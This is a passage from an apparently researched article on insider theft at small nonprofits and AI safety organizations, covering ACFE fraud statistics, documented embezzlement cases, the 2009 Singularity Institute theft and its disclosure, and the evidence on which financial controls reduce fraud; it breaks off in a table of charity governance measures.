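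### Fodor's critique of effective altruism

The best-known version of the trust argument close to AI safety concerns effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has helped build and fund much of the AI safety field. In November 2022, days after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor, James Fodor published *The FTX crisis highlights a deeper cultural problem within EA* (Fodor, 2022) on the movement's online forum. He argued that the collapse was part of a long pattern of weak governance.

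He described EA projects as often run by small groups of young, idealistic people with similar backgrounds who socialize together and sometimes date each other. The culture borrows from startups the practice of finding talented people who share the goals, giving them money, and leaving them alone. People rely on trust and lose interest in building sound institutions. He wrote that discussing governance isn't very high status.

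Fodor gave six examples, including the theft of more than $100,000 from the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization, in 2009, and poor financial records at 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, in 2018. Only the Singularity Institute example describes an insider stealing from a nonprofit. The others concern matters such as record-keeping, weak boards, conflicts of interest and the treatment of staff. They are evidence that controls were weak in places, but not that theft was common.

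Fodor conceded that governance had improved at many of the older organizations and that he had no data on whether these problems are more common in EA than in similar movements. The head of QURI, a small EA research nonprofit, commented on the post that many nonprofits outside EA seem mediocre too, and that critics should compare EA groups with organizations that pay similar salaries. He added that before about 2019, money was tight and the people EA attracted mostly disliked operations work. Another commenter agreed that small nonprofits generally do badly at governance, but thought that EA should at least try to beat a low standard.

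Other commenters questioned the evidence. One pointed out that FTX was not really an EA organization, because most of its employees were not part of the movement, and doubted that better norms in EA would have changed how FTX was run. This seems right to me, since a failure at a cryptocurrency exchange is weak evidence about the bookkeeping at a research charity.

A third reply was that the 2009 theft at the Singularity Institute is a poor example of too little oversight, because the person responsible was reportedly an accountant and finance chief, the kind of person an organization hires to provide oversight. But hiring a finance person does not divide up the work, and one who works alone has more opportunity to commit fraud than anyone else on staff. People in accounting and finance departments committed about 19% of the frauds in ACFE's survey.

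Commenters also disagreed about what sort of person to worry about. One warned that people with psychopathic traits seek out trusting, idealistic communities, but gave no data on how often this happens. Another replied that ordinary people commit most fraud, when they need money, see a gap in controls, and talk themselves into it. The second view fits the fraud triangle better and is consistent with ACFE's finding that few perpetrators had a record.

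The most practical objection was that oversight slows work down. One commenter said that large institutions often have so much oversight that they can hardly act, and that much of it exists only to protect people from blame. This is a good argument against requiring three signatures for a software subscription, but a weaker one against having a second person read the bank statement, which might take an hour a month. An investor and donor in the same discussion distinguished governance, meaning boards and how they make decisions, from controls, such as limits on who can access an account. An organization can adopt basic controls without becoming slow.

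### Urgency, growth and friendship in AI safety

Nobody has measured whether AI safety organizations have weaker controls than other nonprofits of their size, but there are reasons to think the general problems apply to them, perhaps more strongly.

One reason is urgency. Many people in the field think dangerous AI systems could arrive within a few years, so spending an afternoon on expense policies can feel like taking time from the work that matters. Urgency also makes a good excuse for skipping a check, such as when someone needs a payment to go out tonight.

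Rapid growth also exposes these organizations. The field's staff nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, and Petrovits and colleagues found more control problems at growing charities. A director who could remember every payment when the group had three people and one grant can't do so with ten people and five grants, but may not have changed how the group tracks payments.

The field is also so small that friends are often colleagues, board members and grantmakers too. One commenter on Fodor's post listed some of the overlaps in EA as of November 2022. Three of the five board members of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups and conferences, had worked for one of two major funders. The five-person board of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many projects, was responsible for ten of them, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and BlueDot Impact,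 which runs AI safety courses. These arrangements may have changed since then. The overlaps don't mean that anyone did anything wrong, but they left fewer independent people looking at the money.

The preference for insiders can also keep out the people best placed to check the finances. The investor in Fodor's comments said they had sat in several meetings where leaders of EA organizations worried that new board members wouldn't share their goals, and had heard similar worries about hiring finance and accounting professionals. This is one person's account. An accountant can notice that a vendor's bank details match an employee's without having a view on AI risk, and may find it easier to ask why if they have no friends in the field.

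## How do insiders take money from a small organization?

Insiders who steal from a small organization usually get it to pay them, disguising the payment as an ordinary bill, expense, salary or transfer. Some instead intercept money on its way in. Most of these thefts require one person who can both move money and record what it was for. The thefts usually leave a trace in a record the thief doesn't control, such as a bank's or a donor's.

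The table shows how often the main schemes appeared in ACFE's 2026 fraud cases. Payment tampering means forging, altering or redirecting the organization's own payments. Skimming is taking incoming money before anyone records it, and cash larceny is taking it afterwards. The losses and durations are medians across organizations of all sizes.

| Scheme | Under 100 employees | 100 or more employees | Median loss | Median duration |
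|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 28% | 18% | $90,000 | 14 months |
| Expense reimbursements | 19% | 10% | $36,000 | 18 months |
| Check and payment tampering | 18% | 8% | $114,000 | 13 months |
| Skimming | 17% | 6% | $45,000 | 12 months |
| Payroll | 13% | 8% | $63,000 | 13 months |
| Cash larceny | 11% | 6% | $45,000 | 12 months |

These shares of known frauds are higher at small organizations partly because thieves there combine more methods. The shares for all eleven scheme types that ACFE tracks add up to 189% at small organizations, or about 1.9 types per case, and 134% at larger ones, or about 1.3 per case. You'd expect this if a bookkeeper in a small office controls the cards, the payroll and the bank account, while a clerk at a large company can reach only one. One California bookkeeper, whose employers included a county fair association, used both fake bills and a "ghost payroll"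 to pay herself, according to the North Coast Journal.

Charities show a similar mix. Of the 82 cases from religious, charitable and social service organizations, 27% involved billing, 24% expenses and 15% payment tampering.

### False and inflated bills

In a billing scheme, an insider gets the organization to pay an invoice that is fictitious, inflated or for something personal. To do this alone, the insider must be able to add a vendor and approve its invoices, or have an approver who doesn't question them. The invoice is the false record. The scheme leaves evidence in the vendor's address and bank details, and no colleague will have seen the work.

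Marcia Joseph, a senior fiscal officer at a Brooklyn charity, billed her employer through a sham company for nearly 17 years. She submitted more than 500 fictitious invoices totaling $2,339,700, according to the Justice Department's *Former Fiscal Officer for Brooklyn Charity Sentenced to 21 Months’ Imprisonment*. The average invoice was less than $4,700. The invoices described services for education and job training programs in homeless shelters, which the charity might well have bought. If asked, the staff who ran those programs could probably have said that they had never dealt with the company.

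Inflated bills are harder to spot because somebody did the work. The finance director of the US African Development Foundation, a small federal agency, told a staffing vendor to send its bill to a friend's company, which then billed the agency for the same amount plus more than $20,000. The USAID Office of Inspector General described markups of 17% to 66% on such invoices. A reviewer who checked only whether the agency owed money for staffing would have found that it did. To find the markup, the reviewer would have needed the original vendor's bill. The director also steered contracts worth about $617,000 to the friend's company, without competition, for services it never performed, according to the Justice Department.

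### A fictitious contractor in numbers

Suppose the operations manager of the five-person, $1 million nonprofit from earlier invents a data-labeling contractor. The manager opens a business bank account registered at their home address, writes an invoice for $3,000 each month, records it as a research cost and pays it. After 14 months, the median duration of a billing scheme, the nonprofit has lost $42,000. That is less than the $90,000 median loss for billing schemes in ACFE's survey, which would take about $6,400 a month to reach in the same time. A quarter of the schemes cost $20,000 or less.

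The nonprofit spends about $83,000 a month, so the $3,000 invoice is 3.6% of the total and easy to miss. A bank reconciliation that only matches amounts would not expose it, even if an outsider did it, because the books and the bank statement both show $3,000 paid to the contractor. In ACFE's survey, perpetrators created fake paper documents in 39% of cases and forced or altered a reconciliation in only 7%, perhaps because they seldom needed to alter one.

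To catch the theft, someone has to ask who the contractor is. The table shows when different checks would prompt that question.

| Routine check | When it would expose the theft | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves each new vendor and asks which colleague needs the work | Before the first payment | $0 |
| The director reads the list of payees every month | End of month 1 | $3,000 |
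| The treasurer compares contractor spending with the budget every quarter | End of month 3 | $9,000 |
| Someone compares vendors' addresses with employees' once a year | End of month 12 | $36,000 |
| None of these | Month 14, by chance or a tip | $42,000 |

Each of these checks can fail. If the board approved, say, $10,000 a month for contractors, the budget comparison works because the false invoices push spending 30% over that amount. But if the manager also drafted the budget, it probably already includes the fake contractor. The address comparison fails if the fake contractor uses a post office box, although Journal of Accountancy also lists having only a P.O. box as a warning sign. Reading the list of payees each month probably gives the most protection for the effort, since in a team of five the director should know nearly everyone the organization pays.

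When the theft is discovered also affects whether the public hears about it. After six payments, the total is $18,000, which is below this nonprofit's $20,000 disclosure threshold, but the seventh payment takes it over.

Small false invoices can get through the payment systems of much larger organizations. A supervisor at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention submitted at least 46 fraudulent invoices between August 2023 and February 2025 and directed the payments to an account she controlled, WSB-TV reported. The invoices totaled $190,461.50, or about $4,100 each.

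### Personal spending on cards and expense claims

Expense fraud requires less access than the other schemes. An employee needs only a company card, or the right to claim expenses, and a reviewer who doesn't look closely. The employee falsifies the receipt or the stated purpose, but the merchant's order history still shows what the employee bought and where it was sent.

Two employees of a Washington nonprofit spent about $393,000 of its money on Amazon, buying gift cards, electronics and beauty products. The nonprofit required staff to log every card purchase and upload an invoice. They left some purchases out of the log, and one of them made fake invoices for other purchases, according to the Justice Department's *Ex-Employee Sentenced in Theft of $333,000 From Her Former Non-Profit Employer*. Comparing the log with the card statement would have revealed the missing purchases, but the scheme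 was discovered when a new chief financial officer asked why the administration department was buying so much from Amazon.

The same fraud can work without a card, through reimbursement requests. A program director at Children and Families of Iowa, a nonprofit, supported false requests with falsified invoices and receipts, according to KJAN's *Former Iowa Nonprofit Program Director Pleads Guilty to Theft* (2026). McClallen's *Iowa Nonprofit Director Gets 18 Months for $426K Fraud Scheme* (2026) puts the amount at $426,000.

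Most expense frauds are far smaller. They have the lowest median loss in the table and last the longest, and ACFE puts their typical cost at $1,900 a month. At a research group, that amount could pass for one person's flight and hotel for a conference, which may be why these frauds last so long.

### Payroll padding

To steal through payroll, an insider must be able to add a false employee or falsify a pay rate or hours, and then release the payroll without anyone else reading it. The payroll provider's report shows what each person received, and anyone can compare it with the signed employment contracts.

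The best-known version is the ghost employee, someone who draws a salary without working. ELNC, a Michigan preschool nonprofit with 35 employees, paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to an insider's relatives for little or no work, according to the Justice Department (2026). The bookkeeper was a co-conspirator, so dividing the work between her or him and the insider would not have helped. ELNC closed in 2023 because of the fraud. Across all schemes in ACFE's survey, the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $125,000 with two.

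A director who checks the payroll of a five-person team should easily notice a sixth name. Extra pay for a real employee is easier to hide. A South Carolina company's bookkeeper occasionally wrote herself three payroll checks in one pay period, according to *Bookkeeper steals $1.6M from SC company, gets caught while on vacation* (Marnin, 2025). Her supervisor discovered the theft while searching the records for a vendor payment.

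A typical payroll loss would also be large for such a small team. Stealing the median $63,000 over 13 months means taking about $4,800 a month, almost 30% of what the five-person nonprofit spends each month on one employee. An unauthorized 5% raise on a $120,000 salary would add only $500 a month and be much harder to notice.

### Payment tampering

Payment tampering has the highest median loss in the table. The insider needs access to the bank account or the checks, and usually also to the books, because there may be no invoice to explain where the money went. The insider hides the theft by falsifying the accounting entry or the financial report. The bank's record still shows who received the payment, but the thief may alter the copy that colleagues see.

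Forging checks, as Keehn did in Dallas, is an older method. In Fresno, Caldwell transferred money from the arts council's bank accounts to her PayPal accounts and then to her own bank accounts, according to the Justice Department's charging document, *United States of America v. Suliana Caldwell* (2026). One transfer in July 2024 was for $58,750, almost ten times her average, and would have stood out on the original bank statement.

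Caldwell's lawyer said she had written procedures that would have exposed her thefts earlier if people had followed them, ABC30 reported. The judge rejected his argument that the council's safeguards were inadequate.

An outside bookkeeper with bank access can also steal from an organization. One who worked for three small businesses in North Carolina wired their money to her personal accounts from 2019 through 2024, according to the Justice Department. She hid the transfers with phony vendors and false ledger entries, and the businesses lost $975,671. The amounts in the books can match the bank statement even when the payee names don't, so a reviewer needs to compare both.

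### Diverted donations

To divert a donation, an insider has to handle incoming money and also control either the organization's records or its communication with donors. If the insider skims the donation, it never enters the books, so a reconciliation won't reveal the theft. The evidence is with the donor, who has a bank record of the payment and may ask for a receipt.

The bookkeeper of a nonprofit school in Austin told parents to send tuition to a PayPal account that belonged to her consulting business. She had renamed the account after the school, according to the IRS's *Former Austin school bookkeeper sentenced for embezzling over $1m* (2026). The parents believed they had paid the school, so they had no obvious reason to complain.

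Money that passes through an intermediary is also vulnerable to theft, because the final recipient may not know how much to expect. The administrator of a workplace giving program for Virginia state employees stole more than $1.5 million, according to the IRS's *Administrator of charity program for Virginia state employees sentenced for stealing* (2026).

A large grant is probably harder to divert than many small payments, because a foundation that wires $500,000 will normally expect a report, while someone who gives $50 through a website may never contact the organization again. An alleged theft at Girls Inc. of the Island City, a California nonprofit, involved program fees rather than grants, according to the Alameda Post's *Girls Inc. Embezzlement Suspect Arrested, Investigation Ongoing*. The first police report put the loss at roughly $22,000, but detectives now allege more than $460,000.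 The former employee pleaded not guilty.

### Where AI safety work offers similar openings

AI safety organizations have some kinds of spending that many other charities lack, and insiders could use it to hide the same schemes. The examples below are inferences from how these organizations work, not documented thefts.

**Stipends and small grants.** If one manager chooses the recipients, approves the payments and confirms that the work happened, they could pay a friend $5,000 for a literature review nobody will read, then split the money with the friend. PwC's *Mitigating fraud risk in nonprofits* lists collusion with grantees among internal fraud schemes, but gives no example. An honest project that failed may leave much the same paperwork as a fake one, so an undisclosed relationship between the manager and the recipient, or a payment back to the manager, would be stronger evidence of fraud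 than a lack of results.

A fictitious contractor is harder to rule out when the work is supposedly done abroad, because the organization may never meet the engineer it hires and its bank statement may show only the name of a transfer platform. Most contractors abroad are presumably real, and a video call between the contractor and a second member of staff would settle many doubts.

**Event budgets.** A research retreat can produce dozens of bills in a few weeks, many from vendors the group will never use again. An organizer could add a personal hotel stay to the bills or take a kickback from the venue. The closest documented case is from outside AI safety. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the chief operating officer of a New Orleans nonprofit charged the organization for personal events and hid the expenses with falsified contracts.

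An engineer could misuse **cloud and model-usage credits** by running a private project on the organization's account or selling access to it. ACFE would probably count this as theft or misuse of noncash assets, which appeared in 19% of cases at small organizations and had a median loss of $75,000. If a provider donated the credits, their misuse won't appear on the bank statement. The provider's usage log might show which account used them, but research use is irregular, so a spike alone is weak evidence of misuse. Donated cryptocurrency is also easy to overlook in a bank review, and whoever holds the keys can move it.

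### How useful are behavioral warning signs?

Behavioral warning signs are common among known thieves but very weak evidence against any particular person. ACFE asked examiners about 20 behaviors, and 84% of perpetrators had shown at least one. Apart from money troubles and expensive tastes, 17% had an unusually close association with a vendor or customer, 11% were irritable, suspicious or defensive, and 9% had a divorce or family problems. Separately, 45% had experienced a problem at work, such as a poor performance review or fear of losing their job.

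The examiners answered after they knew who was guilty, when ordinary behavior can look suspicious. The lack of a comparison group also matters a lot. Suppose 1 in 100 employees steals, and 30% of honest employees show at least one of the 20 behaviors. Among 1,000 employees, about 8 of the 10 thieves would show a sign, but so would 297 of the 990 honest people, so fewer than 3% of the people showing a sign would be thieves. If only 10% of honest employees showed a sign, the figure would still be about 8%. Apart from the 84% rate for thieves, these numbers are invented, but the result is similar whenever thieves are rare and the signs are common.

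Several signs are probably even less informative in AI safety. ACFE associates a refusal to take vacations with some of the longest-running frauds, but someone who thinks dangerous AI is a few years away may skip vacations for that reason. Fear of losing a job is another sign, but staff on short grants have good reason for it. Closeness to a contractor is also a sign, but in a small field contractors are often friends. Fraud can also occur without visible signs. Examiners reported none in 16% of cases, and Caldwell's lawyer said she lost most of the stolen money in casinos, where her colleagues might never have seen her.

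Signs in the records are better evidence. Honest employees rarely share a home address with a vendor or receive a third paycheck in one pay period, and someone can check either sign against a document from outside the organization. There may still be an innocent explanation. For example, an employee's spouse may have designed the website, in which case there should be a contract, a website and a colleague who knew about the arrangement.

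## What thefts have AI safety organizations suffered?

The best-documented insider theft at an AI safety organization happened in 2009 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The institute reported that a contractor had taken $118,803, about a fifth of its income that year. No later insider theft at one of these organizations seems to be public, though this is weak evidence that the field is safe.

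The institute studied how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and founded Less Wrong, an online forum where supporters and critics argued about the theft for years. Most public details of the theft come from those arguments, which the institute's leaders joined.

### How large was the loss?

The first public figure for the loss was $51,000, much lower than $118,803. The Almanac (2009), a local newspaper in Menlo Park, California, published that figure in its police column in December 2009. Police had made an arrest on charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy in connection with the loss at the institute.

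The higher figure comes from the institute's Form 990 for 2009, which reported that a contractor had misappropriated assets. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), an unaffiliated supporter's review of the institute's tax returns, found the same amount.

The institute does not seem to have explained the gap. One forum reader guessed that it found more money missing after the arrest. This is plausible, since early estimates can be far too low, as with the alleged theft at Girls Inc. in California. Or the $51,000 may have covered only the transactions that police could document at the time.

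According to a forum commenter who had read the return, the institute received $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from its conference in 2009. The theft was 19% of this combined income of $626,825 and 22% of the year's budget of $541,080. In an interview published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute put its expenses at around $500,000 a year, which is consistent with that budget. It also said its visiting fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, so the stolen money would have paid for almost eight months of the program.

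The loss was between the median ($69,000) and the upper quartile ($175,000) for nonprofits in ACFE's 2026 survey, but it was serious because the institute was so small.

The theft also took a large part of the institute's reserves. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of figures from the institute's tax returns, shows net assets of $439,831 at the end of 2010, after a surplus of $270,229 that year. Barring other adjustments, the institute must have started 2010 with about $170,000. Without the theft, it would have had about $288,000. At its 2009 rate of spending, $288,000 would have lasted more than six months, and $170,000 less than four.

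### Why did nobody notice sooner?

Nobody noticed the theft sooner because hardly anyone was monitoring the institute's funds. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, later blamed the loss on this lack of monitoring. A forum commenter who had followed the case understood that only the contractor had the relevant access to the accounts. A contractor with that access is effectively an insider.

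The public accounts don't describe how the contractor took the money or for how long. If the contractor took it all in 2009, the average was about $9,900 a month, while the institute was spending about $45,000 a month. That is a much larger share than the fictitious contractor took in the previous section's example. Someone who read the bank statements every month would probably have asked about losses that large. But conference bills are large and irregular, so a few big payments could have gone unnoticed among them.

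### Did the institute get its money back?

The institute won court judgments for much of the money, but it isn't clear how much it collected. Its tax return for 2009 mentioned a suit for restitution, but in 2011 a commenter on *SIAI—An Examination* wrote that the institute had pressed criminal charges rather than filing a civil suit because it wanted a reputation that would deter future thefts.

In May 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had won stipulated judgments for much of the money and had upcoming court dates for the rest. Stipulated judgments, which a court enters on terms both sides have agreed to, usually come from civil cases, so the institute may have pursued a civil case as well as a criminal one. Muehlhauser didn't mention a conviction. He also dated the theft to 2010, although the arrest was in December 2009, so his summary may be inexact on other points too.

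Winning a judgment also doesn't guarantee payment, since the person who owes the money may not have it. The tax figures on ProPublica show no sign of a large recovery. The institute reported no "other revenue" from 2010 to 2012, and only $3,079 in 2013. Its net assets from 2011 to 2013 also changed by almost exactly its reported revenue minus expenses, so a large repayment is unlikely to have been recorded outside those figures. A repayment could still be included in another figure, for example if the institute counted it as a donation or subtracted it from expenses.

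### Why did the board disclose the theft?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher and a board member, wrote in 2012 that the board had explicitly discussed the fact that it expected to lose support by disclosing, and went ahead anyway. He said the board didn't want secrets that someone could expose and felt that it owed donors honesty.

As another reason, Yudkowsky said he had read that people who embezzle from nonprofits typically steal from many of them before one accepts the embarrassment and prosecutes. He cited no source, and the claim is hard to check. Most perpetrators in ACFE's survey had never been charged with fraud, but that could be because they were first-time thieves or because their earlier victims had kept quiet.

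The board had less choice about disclosure than his account suggests. By current IRS rules, a loss this large at an organization this small is far above the threshold for disclosure on Form 990, so the institute would have had to report it to file an honest return. But few donors read tax returns, and the institute also called the police and wrote to its supporters, which the form did not require. Its president, Michael Vassar, emailed supporters in December 2009. According to a forum summary by someone who saw the email, he wrote that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust, and that pending legal action limited what it could say.

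A commenter in the 2012 discussion said they knew of another charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody, because it expected donors to punish the theft and give no credit for reporting it. The anecdote is anonymous, but it fits Petrovits and colleagues' finding that donors give less after a charity discloses weak controls.

The institute's contribution totals show no such punishment. Contributions rose 75%, from $432,139 in 2009 to $756,002 in 2010, and then fell to $664,211 in 2011. They might have risen more without the theft. They also depended heavily on a few people, so the totals are weak evidence of what smaller donors thought. The institute told GiveWell that $250,000 of a recent year's income had come from the investor Peter Thiel.

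At least one potential donor, the supporter who wrote *SIAI—An Examination*, had read about the theft in the returns and still decided to give more than originally planned.

### Was the disclosure complete?

Outsiders complained that the institute had admitted the theft without explaining it. In the comments on *SIAI—An Examination*, one person asked for legal documents such as a civil complaint, and worried that the institute was suppressing information because it was embarrassing. Another commenter replied that it was a criminal case. The critic then asked for the police report and the contractor's name and contract instead, and asked how publishing them could hurt the institute's chances of recovering the money. The question was fair, though there may have been legal reasons not to publish them.

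The argument continued in 2012, when one commenter blamed part of the damage to the institute's reputation on partial disclosure, which left outsiders to guess what had happened and what the institute had done about it. The commenter wrote that if there were legal reasons for withholding details, nobody had spelled them out. Someone else was fairly sure that the institute had explained them. Both could be right, since Vassar's email gave the legal reason but may have gone only to donors and perhaps newsletter subscribers.

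The institute could probably have said more without naming anyone or discussing the evidence. For example, it could have described which controls were missing and who now checked the accounts. Some of this came out in forum comments more than a year later.

### Karnofsky's criticism

The theft came up again in May 2012, when GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long post on why he would not recommend donating to the institute. Most of it concerned the institute's arguments about AI. But Karnofsky also gave heavy weight to the institute's general competence, because its mission did not involve repeating something that had worked before, which left donors little else to judge it by.

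Holden Karnofsky listed the theft last among six reasons for his low opinion of the Singularity Institute's competence, in a passage reproduced in the forum thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* (2012). The other reasons included weak arguments and a lack of impressive endorsements. He wrote that a theft so large relative to the budget shouldn't happen at such a small organization, and called it "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". He had also seen no satisfactory public account from the institute of what had happened or where the case stood, though he accepted that it might have to leave out some details.

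Commenters on the 2011 post disagreed about how much the theft should count against the institute. One argued that a failure of controls is evidence of future failures, which seems right if nothing changes afterwards. Another argued that stealing code is not much harder than stealing from a bank account, so donors should ask whether an organization that lost its money could protect dangerous AI research. A third, who had no ties to the institute, was at least 95% confident that its rules for AI code were far stricter than its rules for money, but based this on an old planning document, not on knowledge of what the staff did. Others pointed out that the institute wasn't close to building a dangerous AI system.

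People with experience of other charities were more forgiving. One had watched several small nonprofits take years to adopt basic management, and thought the institute was normal. The comparison is probably fair, but it excuses the institute only if donors expect no more than average competence.

Muehlhauser reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's post and agreed that its complaints about the institute's past organizational competence were largely correct. Karnofsky counted his agreement in the institute's favor.

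### What did the institute change?

The institute added basic checks within about two years and later had outsiders examine its accounts. The dates come from Muehlhauser's 2012 account, the comments on *SIAI—An Examination*, and MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page, which lists its financial reports.

| When | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | The institute hires the manager who starts many of the later improvements |
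| February 2010 | The board begins to meet monthly |
| December 2010 | Staff begin to compile monthly financial reports |
| By 2011 | Board members can view the bank accounts online and go over transactions at meetings |
| By May 2012 | The institute has consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people check them regularly |
| Accounts for 2012 | An independent accountant reviews the financial statements for the first time |
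| Accounts for 2016 | An independent auditor examines them for the first time |

The board also changed, and by 2011 it consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. This probably improved oversight, because donors have a reason to care how the institute spends its money, but it also gave the institute's funders a majority on its board.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed about why the improvements had taken so long. Yudkowsky wrote that they could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser replied that many had cost very little, including having a few people monitor the accounts, and that beginners' guides to running a nonprofit covered them. He also wrote that the institute had ignored its accountant's recommendations. Yudkowsky later clarified that neither he nor the people he had hoped would run the institute had been able to do it well, and that funding had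 kept it going until it found someone who could.

Muehlhauser has the better argument about the theft itself. An organization that can pay for a conference can afford to have a second person read its bank statements. Outside accountants are harder to afford. When a commenter asked in 2012 why the institute had no audit, Muehlhauser answered that it first needed a bookkeeper to put the books in order, and that both the bookkeeper and the audit would cost money. He offered to let donors earmark gifts for them.

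The institute's first audit covered 2016, seven years after the theft. That was also the first year its revenue passed $2 million, the level at which California requires a charity to have an audit. The timing suggests that the law, more than the theft, prompted the audit.

### What can a single case show?

The case shows that an insider can take a fifth of a small AI safety organization's annual income when nobody else checks the accounts, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens.

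The lack of later cases doesn't show much either. Suppose the field had an average of 40 organizations a year from 2010 to 2025 (an assumption for illustration, since most of today's groups are recent). That makes 640 organization-years. About one charity in 1,000 disclosed a diversion in 2010. At that rate, the chance of seeing no disclosures at all would be

0.999^640 ≈ 53%

So a clean record since 2009 is about what you'd expect if AI safety organizations were no different from other charities. If one organization in 100 had a theft each year and every theft became public, the chance of a clean record would be about 0.2%. If victims disclosed just one theft in ten, the chance would rise to 53%. You therefore can't tell from public information whether thefts are rare or ten times as common but mostly undisclosed.

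The one known case is probably unusual. It became public because the victim called the police, reported the loss on its tax return and wrote to its donors, and because its supporters argued about it in public. An organization that quietly dismissed its bookkeeper and absorbed a $15,000 loss might have left no public record.

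## Which controls have been shown to reduce fraud?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on insider fraud at small nonprofits, so there is no strong proof that any control works there. Studies of other workplaces support having someone check employees' transactions, and a large study of charities supports independent audits. The most widely quoted figures, from ACFE's 2026 survey, probably overstate how well many controls work.

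### ACFE's comparison of 18 controls

For each of 18 controls, ACFE compared the victim organizations that had the control when the fraud happened with those that didn't. The table shows ten of the 18. Proactive data monitoring means searching payment records for suspicious patterns, such as two vendors with the same bank account. A surprise audit is an unannounced check of the books. An audit committee is a group of board members who oversee the accounts and the auditor.

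| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Difference | Median months to discovery, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $84,000 | $186,000 | 55% | 10 and 18 |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 | $150,000 | 53% | 9 and 16 |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 50% | 12 and 18 |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 50% | 8 and 16 |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 | $128,000 | 49% | 8 and 12 |
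| Employee support programs | $80,000 | $125,000 | 36% | 12 and 12 |
| External audit of financial statements | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% | 12 and 15 |
| Hotline | $100,000 | $150,000 | 33% | 12 and 17 |
| Independent audit committee | $100,000 | $125,000 | 20% | 12 and 15 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 7% | 8 and 12 |

The median loss was lower with each of the 18 controls. ACFE mostly calls these differences associations, but it also says that the presence of a control "reduced" losses by an average of 37%, a causal claim that the survey can't support.

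### Why the differences are not effects

Every organization in the survey had a fraud, so the data leave out any theft that a control prevented. The table therefore cannot measure prevention, and could at most show that a control limits the damage once someone has begun to steal.

Organizations that have one control also tend to have others. An organization where a manager reviews transactions probably has a code of conduct and an outside auditor too, and it may be better run overall. ACFE compares one control at a time, so the difference it reports for each control also reflects the others. If the differences were separate effects that multiplied, the top four controls in the table would together cut losses by 95%, and all 18 would reduce a $100,000 theft to less than $20.

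Organizations that have a particular control may have lower fraud losses for reasons unrelated to that control. For example, employee support programs, which help staff with problems such as addiction or debt, are associated with a bigger difference in losses than external audits are. The programs may relieve some of the pressure that leads people to steal, but it seems more likely that organizations that can afford them have lower losses because they can also afford accountants.

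Better detection can lower the median detected loss without saving any money. Suppose two groups of nonprofits each suffer the same seven thefts: $5,000, $10,000, $20,000, $40,000, $80,000, $160,000 and $320,000. In one group, managers review old transactions after the thefts are over and find all seven. The other group has no review and never notices the two smallest. The median detected loss is $40,000 in the first group and $80,000 in the second, although both groups lost the same amount.

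| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Total stolen | $635,000 | $635,000 |
| Thefts found | 7 | 5 |
| Median loss among thefts found | $40,000 | $80,000 |

The median is 50% lower with review, the same difference that ACFE reports for surprise audits, even though both groups lost the same amount. The durations have the same problem if small thefts also tend to be short. Real reviews presumably catch some thieves earlier, but these medians don't show how much of the difference comes from that.

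The exact order of the controls means little either. Nine of the 18 have a median loss of exactly $100,000 when the control is present, probably because examiners report round numbers. The percentages also change a lot between editions. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), external audits and hotlines were among four controls associated with losses at least 50% lower, but two years later the reduction for both was 33%. The reduction for surprise audits fell from 66% in ACFE's *2008 Report to the Nation on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2008), where the median loss was $70,000 with them and $207,000 without, to 50% in 2026. Audits are unlikely to have become that much less useful.

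ACFE's claim about fraud training has a different flaw. It states that employees whose organizations offered training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of the employees who did so had training and 29% didn't. But 67% of all the victim organizations trained their employees. If training made no difference, you'd expect about 67% of the tips to come from trained employees anyway. Adjusting for this gives a much smaller ratio:

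(71 ÷ 67) ÷ (29 ÷ 33) ≈ 1.2

ACFE reports that nonprofits with employee training found frauds after a median of 8 months, compared with 18 months at those without it. Training may explain the difference, but it could equally come from the other controls that usually go with it. The comparison is also rough because organizations that offer training tend to be larger and have more employees who could send a tip.

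### What about segregation of duties?

Segregation of duties is the obvious remedy when one person pays the bills and keeps the books, but it is not among the 18 controls. The survey's evidence for it is indirect. In the 33% of cases that examiners blamed mainly on a lack of controls, the median loss was 43% higher than in the survey as a whole. But "lack of controls" could mean that nobody separated the duties, that nobody reconciled the bank account, or something else.

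Segregation of duties would not have stopped every fraud in the survey, because overrides and collusion can both defeat it. Examiners blamed an override in another 19% of cases, and 49% of the frauds involved at least two people. The most common partner was another employee.

The thefts in Fresno and Nebraska also suggest that segregation of duties would help, but they are weak evidence because people rarely write about small offices where one person does everything and no money goes missing. Experiments on joint approval test one part of segregation more directly.

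### Eleven measures at 1,528 charities

Harris and colleagues avoided the biggest problem with ACFE's comparison by including charities that had not disclosed a theft. They matched each of their 764 diversions with a same-year return from a charity that reported none, worked in the same broad field, and had similar total expenses. The median charity in the sample spent a little under $1 million a year, so among the large studies, this one covers charities closest in size to a small research nonprofit.

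Charities also report on their governance in Form 990, so the researchers could compare the two groups on eleven measures. They then used a regression to estimate how each measure was related to diversions with the other ten held constant. The regression also adjusted for each charity's size, age, growth, share of spending on programs, and number of revenue sources.

| Measure | Charities with a diversion | Matched charities | Fewer diversions after adjustment? |
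|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | 52% | 67% | Yes |
| Management kept in-house | 86% | 92% | Yes |
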